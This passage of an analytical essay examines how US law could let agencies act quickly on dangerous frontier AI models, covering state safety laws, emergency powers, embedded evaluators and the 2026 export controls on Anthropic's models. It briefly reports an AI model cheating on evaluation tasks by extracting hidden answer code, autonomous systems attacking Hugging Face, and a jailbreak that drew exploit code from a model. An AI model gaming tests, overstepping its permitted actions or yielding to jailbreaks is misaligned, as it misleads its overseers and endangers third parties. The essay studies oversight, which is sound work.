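The complaint that companies will produce documents instead of safety applies to these laws, though Bagley's complaint about agencies does not directly apply. Coglianese and Nash (2006) compare management-based strategies to the planning that NEPA imposes on agencies. Under these laws, as under NEPA, a bad finding does not have to stop the project. A developer may publish a frightening test result and release the model the same day, unless its own framework rules that out.

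Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A promise to "consider test results carefully" is nearly impossible to break, unlike a promise not to release a model that scores above 20 percent on a particular test. The record of such rules elsewhere is not very encouraging either. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, find that they can bring improvements, but that these are too small or unreliable for environmental protection to depend on.

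The defense of the laws is that the alternatives are worse, because regulators can't count catastrophes and the technology changes too quickly for them to prescribe how developers should prevent them. Under those conditions, Coglianese and Lazer's table leaves only a management-based rule. Developers know far more about their models than any state office does, and requiring them to look for dangers can reveal some they had no commercial reason to study.

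The AI laws are also stronger than some older planning rules. A Massachusetts law requires factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but the plans are secret and the factories don't have to follow them. A frontier developer must publish its framework, apart from redactions, and follow it. The statutes impose these duties directly, so no agency had to finish a rulemaking first, as the Commerce Department would have had to for its abandoned reporting rule. The duties are also more closely tied to catastrophic risk than the impact assessments that Colorado dropped and the European Union postponed.

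The defense is right about the type of rule, but that does not justify the gaps in these laws. In meat plants, inspectors can test the product themselves, and bad meat is a violation regardless of the plant's plan. The AI laws have no equivalent. A state could let its own staff or the Illinois auditors repeat some of a developer's tests, and could set a minimum safeguard for any model that scores above a given level. The scores would still be an imperfect proxy, but the developer would no longer be the only one choosing the test, running it and deciding what counts as a bad result. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so they have a way to pay the staff if they can find people able to do the work.

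## Giving an expert agency the power to act quickly

None of the three state laws sets a level of risk at which officials may take a model off the market. Suppose Congress wanted a federal agency to be able to do so within days. A decision to suspend one named model is an order, so notice and comment, which applies to rules, would not be the main obstacle. Orders are slow because the agency may doubt its own legal power, it may have to hold a hearing first, and the developer may sue.

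| Design | What it removes | What check remains | Where US law uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear statutory power | Most arguments over whether the agency may act at all | The limits in the statute | Aviation safety |
| Emergency order that expires | The hearing before the order | A fresh decision before the order lapses | New street drugs, suspect food |
| Comment after the rule | The comment period before the rule takes effect | Later comments and a deadline for a permanent rule | Workplace safety |
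| Deadline with a stated result | The agency's option to take as long as it likes | The agency can still object in time | Drug trials, new chemicals |
| Narrow court review | Long lawsuits over the whole decision | A quick ruling on a few questions | Pilots' licenses, foreign investment |

### Emergency powers in existing law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the broadest emergency powers. If its administrator believes that an emergency threatens air safety, the FAA can issue orders or rules immediately, without notice or the APA's procedures, as long as it also begins an ordinary proceeding. An AI statute could similarly let an agency suspend access to a model if it found that the model gave substantial help with, say, attacks on hospitals.

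The wording of an emergency power would matter, because courts resist broad uses of vague ones. In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used its emergency power to require vaccination or weekly testing for about 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later because Congress had not clearly authorized so broad a public health measure.

Product safety law gives officials less freedom. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission considers a product an imminent hazard, it has to ask a federal judge to seize the product or order a recall. Under a similar AI law, the agency would have to convince a judge before it could stop a developer's sales. This would protect the developer from a careless order, but the judge would have to assess a technical test in a hurry.

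Agencies with strong powers do not always use them quickly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data linked the crash to the earlier one. Its grounding order had no end date and stayed in force for 20 months.

An expiry date forces an agency to justify a restriction again if it wants to extend it. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new street drug on 30 days' notice, but the ban lasts two years, or three at most, unless the agency completes the ordinary process. The Food and Drug Administration can hold suspect food for up to 30 days. The shorter limit suits frontier models better because they are short-lived. Congress would also have to limit renewals, or an agency could impose a permanent ban without a hearing by repeatedly reissuing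 a 30-day order.

Sometimes the agency would need a rule for all developers, such as a new testing requirement. One possible model is OSHA's emergency standards, which take effect on publication and also serve as proposals. OSHA then takes comments and has six months to issue a permanent standard. An ordinary interim final rule has no such deadline.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when the agency misses it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may begin 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. Makers of new industrial chemicals had a similar right after 90 days until 2016, when Congress required them to wait for the Environmental Protection Agency's decision, however long it takes. If the agency is late, it refunds the company's fee. A refund is a weak penalty, but the idea is useful for AI because it puts some pressure on a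 slow agency without allowing the release of a product that nobody has checked.

Pilots have the quickest form of review. When the FAA revokes a pilot's license in an emergency, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit took 200 days, but a developer with the same rights as a pilot would know in about a week whether its model had to stay offline during the appeal.

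Congress can also bar judicial review almost entirely, as it has for the president's decisions to block foreign purchases of American businesses. But the Constitution still requires some procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. An AI developer could probably claim the same right.

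### A proposal to exempt AI rules

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask for a broader exemption. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt dangerous AI development. Mark and Scher consider a licensing system in which a developer would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run such a system, so Congress would have to create that authority, and that ordinary procedure is too slow for the agency that received it.

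Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt the system from notice and comment, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They estimate that approval for a standard set of questions to developers can take up to 208 days. That total omits the budget office's 60-day review, which they also list, and including it brings the maximum to 268 days. They point out that the agency might have to start again whenever it changed its safety tests.

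These delays affect general rules and standard forms much more than emergency orders, and the Paperwork Reduction Act already exempts investigations of particular companies. The proposed exemption would therefore matter most for the rules on which models need a license and which tests they have to pass.

Mark and Scher want to keep a good deal of procedure for decisions on individual licenses, because a court might treat a ban on releasing a model as a restraint on speech. They argue that to survive that challenge, a licensing law needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They draw these conditions partly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films.

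They also expect courts to require a hearing before the agency takes away a license, except when the danger is imminent. They base the exception on a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry without a hearing. They reason that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than spoiled food, so courts would probably allow a quick suspension. That is plausible, but the size of the danger is only part of the test. An inspector can tell fairly reliably when poultry has gone bad, and the owner in the Chicago case could sue afterward if the inspector was wrong. Nobody can yet judge a model's danger that reliably, so mistakes are more likely and the case for a prompt hearing after the suspension is stronger.

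It is also hard to keep standards clear when the agency is exempt from public comment. If it can change its tests overnight, a developer halfway through training may not know which tests its model will have to pass. Mark and Scher suggest starting from the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. Those are specific and available, but the companies would then have written the first draft of their own regulation. Having no standard is worse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) complained that even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to get a powerful model released.

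### How bank supervision works

Bank supervisors rarely need emergency orders because their examiners are already inside the bank. Federal bank examiners work at the largest banks all year, and the law requires a full on-site examination of most large and midsize banks at least every twelve months. Examiners can ask for any record. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, management and other measures, and list the problems its directors have to fix.

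Nearly all of this is confidential. A bank may not publish its rating or the examiners' report without permission, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts both from disclosure. Examiners mostly rely on informal pressure, since a bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and may not get approval for a merger. If that fails, the regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside.

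Bank supervision involves almost no public comment, little litigation and, in most cases, no published reasons. It works partly because examiners can fall back on formal power. Frontier AI resembles banking in that a few large companies run complex systems that outsiders can't observe. But bank examiners have decades of experience with failed banks and fairly good measures of a bank's health, and AI regulators have neither.

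Even with those advantages, supervisors can be slow. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, and to gather more proof and demonstrate due process before acting. No statute required those steps, so the case supports Mattingley's point that agencies create much of their own procedure.

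Close contact also encourages capture. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to find out what it had missed before the financial crisis. He found that examiners deferred too much to banks, and one manager told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Federal law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised, but it can't stop them from adopting the views of the bank's staff.

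Closed dealings can hide pressure on companies as well as favors to them. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent private letters asking more than twenty banks to pause or hold back on cryptocurrency business. The public saw the letters only after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. As Bagley would expect, a business was behind the records request, in this case the crypto company Coinbase, but the request still exposed something the public had reason to know.

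### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the first such arrangement, with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish, but it can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

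OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models misbehave, and Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
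| What they can see | Any bank record | About what an employee can see | Whatever each agreement covers |
| What the public sees | Very little | Reports with redactions | Reports with redactions |
| Power to order a change | Yes | None | None |

The terms at OpenAI are fairly narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

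Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people working at OpenAI for four months will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. They can publish what OpenAI employees tell them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he says it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

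Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

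METR's experience shows that more access and more openness don't necessarily go together. In June, METR (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions about the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

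Under the new terms, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe most of what was missing. The earlier October review had relied only on a report that Anthropic wrote, so there was probably less to redact. METR saw more evidence for the later assessment, but readers can't check much of it, so they have to trust METR's judgment more.

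Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks trust in METR is misplaced. He points out that METR has admitted to strong social ties between its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. He also argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. He wrote before Anthropic published the terms, but his last objection still applies because Anthropic, unlike a bank with its examiners, can ask METR to leave.

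Congress could give evaluators a legal right of access, or give a public agency its own examiners. It would then have to decide how much the evaluators or examiners may publish. Bank examiners keep their findings secret partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. AI has no close equivalent to a bank run, so an AI regulator could publish more, while withholding trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

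### How much an expert can know

AI companies hold much of the knowledge that an expert agency would need to act without much outside checking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. By that argument, an agency that tested only finished models would have missed it.

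The FAA is among the most expert regulators, but it still depended on Boeing for information. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. As a result of the deception, the FAA left the software out of a key report on pilot training. Emergency powers are of little use if an agency doesn't know about the danger, so an AI regulator would need its own access to company records and penalties for lying.

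Experts with good access can still get very uncertain results. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure how long a software task could take a human before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust and based its overall judgment partly on other test scores from OpenAI.

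Suppose a law let an agency suspend any model that could do 100 hours of work. Whether the agency could suspend GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how it counted cheating. Specialists are better placed than a judge to make that choice, but they should have to explain it, and a developer should be able to point out a mistake. A short written explanation issued with the order would be enough, and the agency could write one in a day.

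### Who can fire the experts

An expert agency also needs some protection from political pressure if its findings are to matter. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, let the president remove its leaders only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as the National Constitution Center explains.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit is unconstitutional. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority reasoned that commissioners who write rules, enforce them and decide cases exercise executive power, so the president must be able to remove them at will. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* describes the decision as applying generally to multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. An AI commission that could suspend models would almost certainly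 be one of these agencies.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it refused to let the president remove Governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. The majority relied on a tradition, going back to the First Bank of the United States, of keeping monetary policy out of politics. An AI regulator has no comparable history, so Congress probably can't copy the Federal Reserve, Bagley's best example of a respected agency with few procedures.

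This makes removing procedure riskier. When Bagley wrote in 2019, one could hope that an agency free to act quickly would be somewhat independent. Now a president who wanted to help a friendly developer or punish a critic could fire an agency head who refused. If the agency also worked without published standards or court review, outsiders might never learn why a model was no longer available. Loesel's fear that an administration will use approvals to extract concessions is more serious under those conditions.

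Procedure also kept Cook in office for the time being. The Court found that the president owed her at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and that he had not given her these.

Congress could still separate the technical finding from the decision. Career staff would run the tests and publish a summary, and the agency's head, whom the president could remove, would decide whether to suspend the model. A head who rejected the staff's finding would have to explain why in writing. The president could still get the result he wanted, but he couldn't easily pass it off as the experts' view. For this to work, the staff would have to be safe from dismissal, but as Paul, Weiss notes, the Court has not settled whether its reasoning extends to civil servants.

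## The US controls on frontier models in 2026 as a test of fast action

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two frontier models off the market within hours. It held no hearing, published no finding and set no end date. Bagley expects agencies with less procedure to be more capable, prompt and fair, and expects the public to accept them as a result. The government's AI controls that summer involved almost no procedure, so they are a rough test of that expectation.

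### From June to November

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary testing scheme. The Federal Register text gives agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The order also requires them to design a scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify what happens if officials are still testing when the 30 days run out.

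Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before any such scheme existed. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the night of June 11 about a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards.

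A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. He required a license, "until further notice," before any foreign person anywhere could have either model, according to the text reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

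As OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI launched the model on June 26 with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, after more testing by CAISI.

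The White House announced that it had met the order's August 1 deadline for the testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

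### The law behind the letter

Lutnick could act this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts almost everything the Commerce Department does under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and court review. The main exception is civil penalties, which the department can impose only after a hearing.

A letter to one company is more like an order than a rule, so notice and comment probably wouldn't have applied anyway. The exemption from court review matters more, because Anthropic could not argue under the APA that the government had acted arbitrarily in imposing an export control, as it could in the supply-chain cases.

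The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. A regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, lets the bureau tell a single company that it needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It keeps the letters private, and a public rule often follows. The June restriction was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world, including those employed by Anthropic.

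Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law extends this far. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order also covered people such as a nurse in Canada. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but Fable's users never see its code or weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on huge numbers of the first model's answers. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ready-to-run software, though laboriously, and the rules on revealing technology to foreigners still exclude such software.

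Rozenshtein (2026) is more generous in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the authority plausible. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little need for if existing law clearly covered such access.

Export law also has some procedural requirements. Besides the regulation, Lutnick cited the act's section on emerging technologies. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether he had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that they believed the section requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and needed none.

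### What the companies could do about it

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | License requirement, with penalties for violations | Request |
| Warning | Disputed | About a month of talks before the launch |
| Reasons | A general risk of foreign military use, without specifics | None in public |
| Way out | Negotiate, apply for a license, or sue on narrow grounds | Refuse, or negotiate |
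| Length | 19 days | 13 days |

Anthropic and the administration disagree about the warning. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the June 9 launch and that officials didn't object. Both accounts could be true, since the source's concerns the launch and Sacks's concerns the jailbreak that Amazon reported afterward.

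*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, describes the danger that Lutnick gave as a reason for the controls. He didn't explain how the models created it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

Negotiations took the place of an appeal. According to Fortune (2026), Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed out of the talks to reduce friction. The company had filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

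Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable, sued on June 23. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a judge would have had little left to order. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because a company can't easily ask a court to overturn a request it has agreed to.

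### Speed, and what it did for security

The government did very well on speed. Lutnick wrote within about a day of Amazon's call, and agencies finished the testing framework in 60 days. The Biden administration's proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers was still unfinished after 448 days.

The government was slower to notice the problem, which it learned of from Amazon two days after the launch. Anthropic says it had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. If officials had found the weakness during that testing, they could have asked for a fix before anyone depended on the model.

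Whether the controls made anyone safer depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

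Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so a government laboratory could have checked the claim in an afternoon. Lutnick and Kessler defended the decision without publishing a comparison of their own. If Anthropic is right, the controls withheld abilities that an attacker could already get from a Chinese company. They also took a much stronger model away from the people who use it to find and fix flaws.

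An export control was an odd choice for this purpose, since a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, every American user would have kept access. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The controls produced some changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also wrongly stops ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because early access gives officials a chance to find the next weakness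 before a launch. Some of the promises continued earlier cooperation, so they can't all be credited to the letter.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This reported finding conflicts with the government's view that the old safeguards were inadequate. The best argument for using force is Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused a polite request, but nobody has published the exchange.

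Even less is known about GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the code behind two major web browsers but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. A staged release can let defenders search for flaws before attackers get the same tool, but thirteen days with about 20 partners is a short head start. Neither OpenAI nor the government has shown what the partners fixed in that time.

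### Expertise and fairness

Kessler told Congress that the June decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that such work belonged to CAISI. CAISI is the right office for it and had experience with Anthropic's models, but it is tiny and, according to the published timeline, had about a day to judge Amazon's report.

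The other agencies involved were not obviously better prepared. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury, which the order lists first among the agencies designing the framework, has expertise in bank security but not in AI generally. Commerce had only a consulting role under the order, yet it was the one that acted. Bagley's argument assumes that procedure prevents agencies from using expertise they already have, but here expertise was scarce, and acting faster couldn't supply it.

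The action raises a fairness problem because only Anthropic received a letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply export controls to models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against a company he was already fighting in court. The GPT-5.6 restriction two weeks later is some evidence against a vendetta, because it shows that officials worried about OpenAI's model too. But OpenAI got a month of talks and a request, while Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening about a product already on sale.

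There may be a good explanation. Asking for restraint is easier before a launch than after one, and Anthropic may have been stubborn. The House members asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. If the department had published its standard, outsiders could have answered that question themselves.

The framework's secrecy also favors the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers have read the framework, while officials largely left out developers of open-source models. Small developers can at least write in during a public comment period, even if larger companies dominate it, but they can't take part at all when the framework is secret.

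### Public trust

The evidence on trust comes from politicians and advocacy groups, not polls, and most of it is bad for the administration. According to Stan, groups on both the left and the right want the framework published. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy alleges in its lawsuit that the secrecy could hide corruption. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

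Bagley offers the Federal Reserve and the military as respected agencies with little procedure. Both built their reputations over generations, and the Federal Reserve publishes and explains its interest-rate decisions. The AI controls had no such record and came with no explanation. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since publishing a list of hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But that doesn't explain why the administration won't say which companies have seen the framework or when it starts.

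### Licensing, alliance or last resort

The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system because the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and influences when models are released to the public. It argues that after June 12 no developer could treat a government request as optional. OpenAI's behavior fits that reading, since it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 even though it said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default." In the fall, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a model with a foreign government (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

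When reporters wrote that OpenAI had a green light to launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed to the order's language on licensing. Conner thinks the export controls starkly contradict that language. The order's text doesn't fully support either position. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, but a later section preserves every power that agencies already had. The order therefore didn't create a licensing system, but it didn't forbid one under another law.

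The description is literally accurate for Anthropic, which needed a license for 18 days. For other developers, "licensing" is a prediction about what would happen to a company that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. Kessler came close to confirming the licensing prediction when he was asked how the government would get the next company to come forward. He said that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal."

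In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar Heath describes the relationship between the government and the leading AI companies as an alliance, while Conner describes it as coercion. Heath uses "chokepoint state" for a government that rules by controlling access to something everyone needs, such as money, visas or technology, and uses that control to reward friends and punish enemies. He argues that the leading AI companies had reasons to welcome the order. A review that favors "trusted partners" would protect them from smaller competitors, and the government could help keep a model among those partners indefinitely, because the order never promises that the public will get access.

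Heath wrote before the export controls, and events since then have only partly supported his theory. Large companies helped to shape a secret framework, much as he predicted. But the first company to suffer, Anthropic, was one of the insiders, and both Fable and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks. Heath's account explains why a company might tolerate discretionary power while it has friends in government, but Anthropic's experience gives companies a reason to reconsider.

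Libertarians such as Kevin Frazier, who also criticizes state AI laws, objected as strongly as anyone. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published the day after the letter, Frazier (2026) argued that Anthropic couldn't have known the rule in advance, that the public learned of the decision from the company and not the government, and that the legal authority was doubtful. He added that like cases should be treated alike, so if the concern was real, other labs should have received letters too. His objection is consistent with his criticism of state laws, since he wants few duties on companies and firm limits on officials, which is nearly the reverse of what Bagley wants.

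The administration argues that it faced an urgent danger, used a power Congress had given it, and gave the models back once the company cooperated. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that talks had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." An official who believed that a foreign army could misuse Fable within days would have been irresponsible to open a comment period, and few of the critics dispute that. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The administration and its critics disagree about what officials should have to show, and to whom.

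### Procedure as protection against abuse

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, opponents of cutting procedure have argued that it lets a government act as quickly for bad reasons as for good ones. An administration may use agencies to punish its critics, extract favors or help friends, and notice, written reasons and court review make this harder.

In Anthropic's supply-chain cases, courts examined the government's reasons, and Judge Rita Lin concluded that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate," as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In Anthropic's other dispute with the government, over the export controls, no court reached the government's reasons. Those reasons may have been honest, but the public has no way to tell.

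Conner imagines a president abusing this kind of discretion by naming his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's, or by holding back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but under a secret framework the victims might not find out.

Bagley's reply, written during Trump's first term, is that administrative law outlasts any president. Procedures that lawmakers add to restrain one president will also slow the next, who may want to regulate AI sensibly, and industry's lawyers will use every one of them. This is a good argument against adding procedures to all agencies out of alarm at a single administration, but it is weaker for a power that already exists. The next president will inherit the June letter as a precedent, along with the APA exemption that made it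 possible, so unchecked discretion also outlasts a president. Elections are also a slow remedy for a developer whose model is blocked.

A second reply is that the episode lacked much more than procedure. Congress had never passed a law on when the government may withdraw an AI model, and officials had published no standard for what makes a model too dangerous. Bagley doesn't ask agencies to act without such a law or standard, so the June controls can't show what his reforms would do in an agency with a clear mandate. Some of the worst features of the episode came from the missing statute, such as the use of a rule about foreign military intelligence to deal with a jailbreak.

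Heavy procedure may have contributed to the problem. If an ordinary rule takes years, an official who fears an attack this month will look for a tool that avoids the process. Just Security's analysis of the directive argued that unless the government considers broader AI safety rules, the department may have no tool except private letters to one company at a time. Bagley could fairly say that a quicker public route would have made the secret one less tempting. But Kessler's remark suggests that this administration didn't want even a quick public rule.

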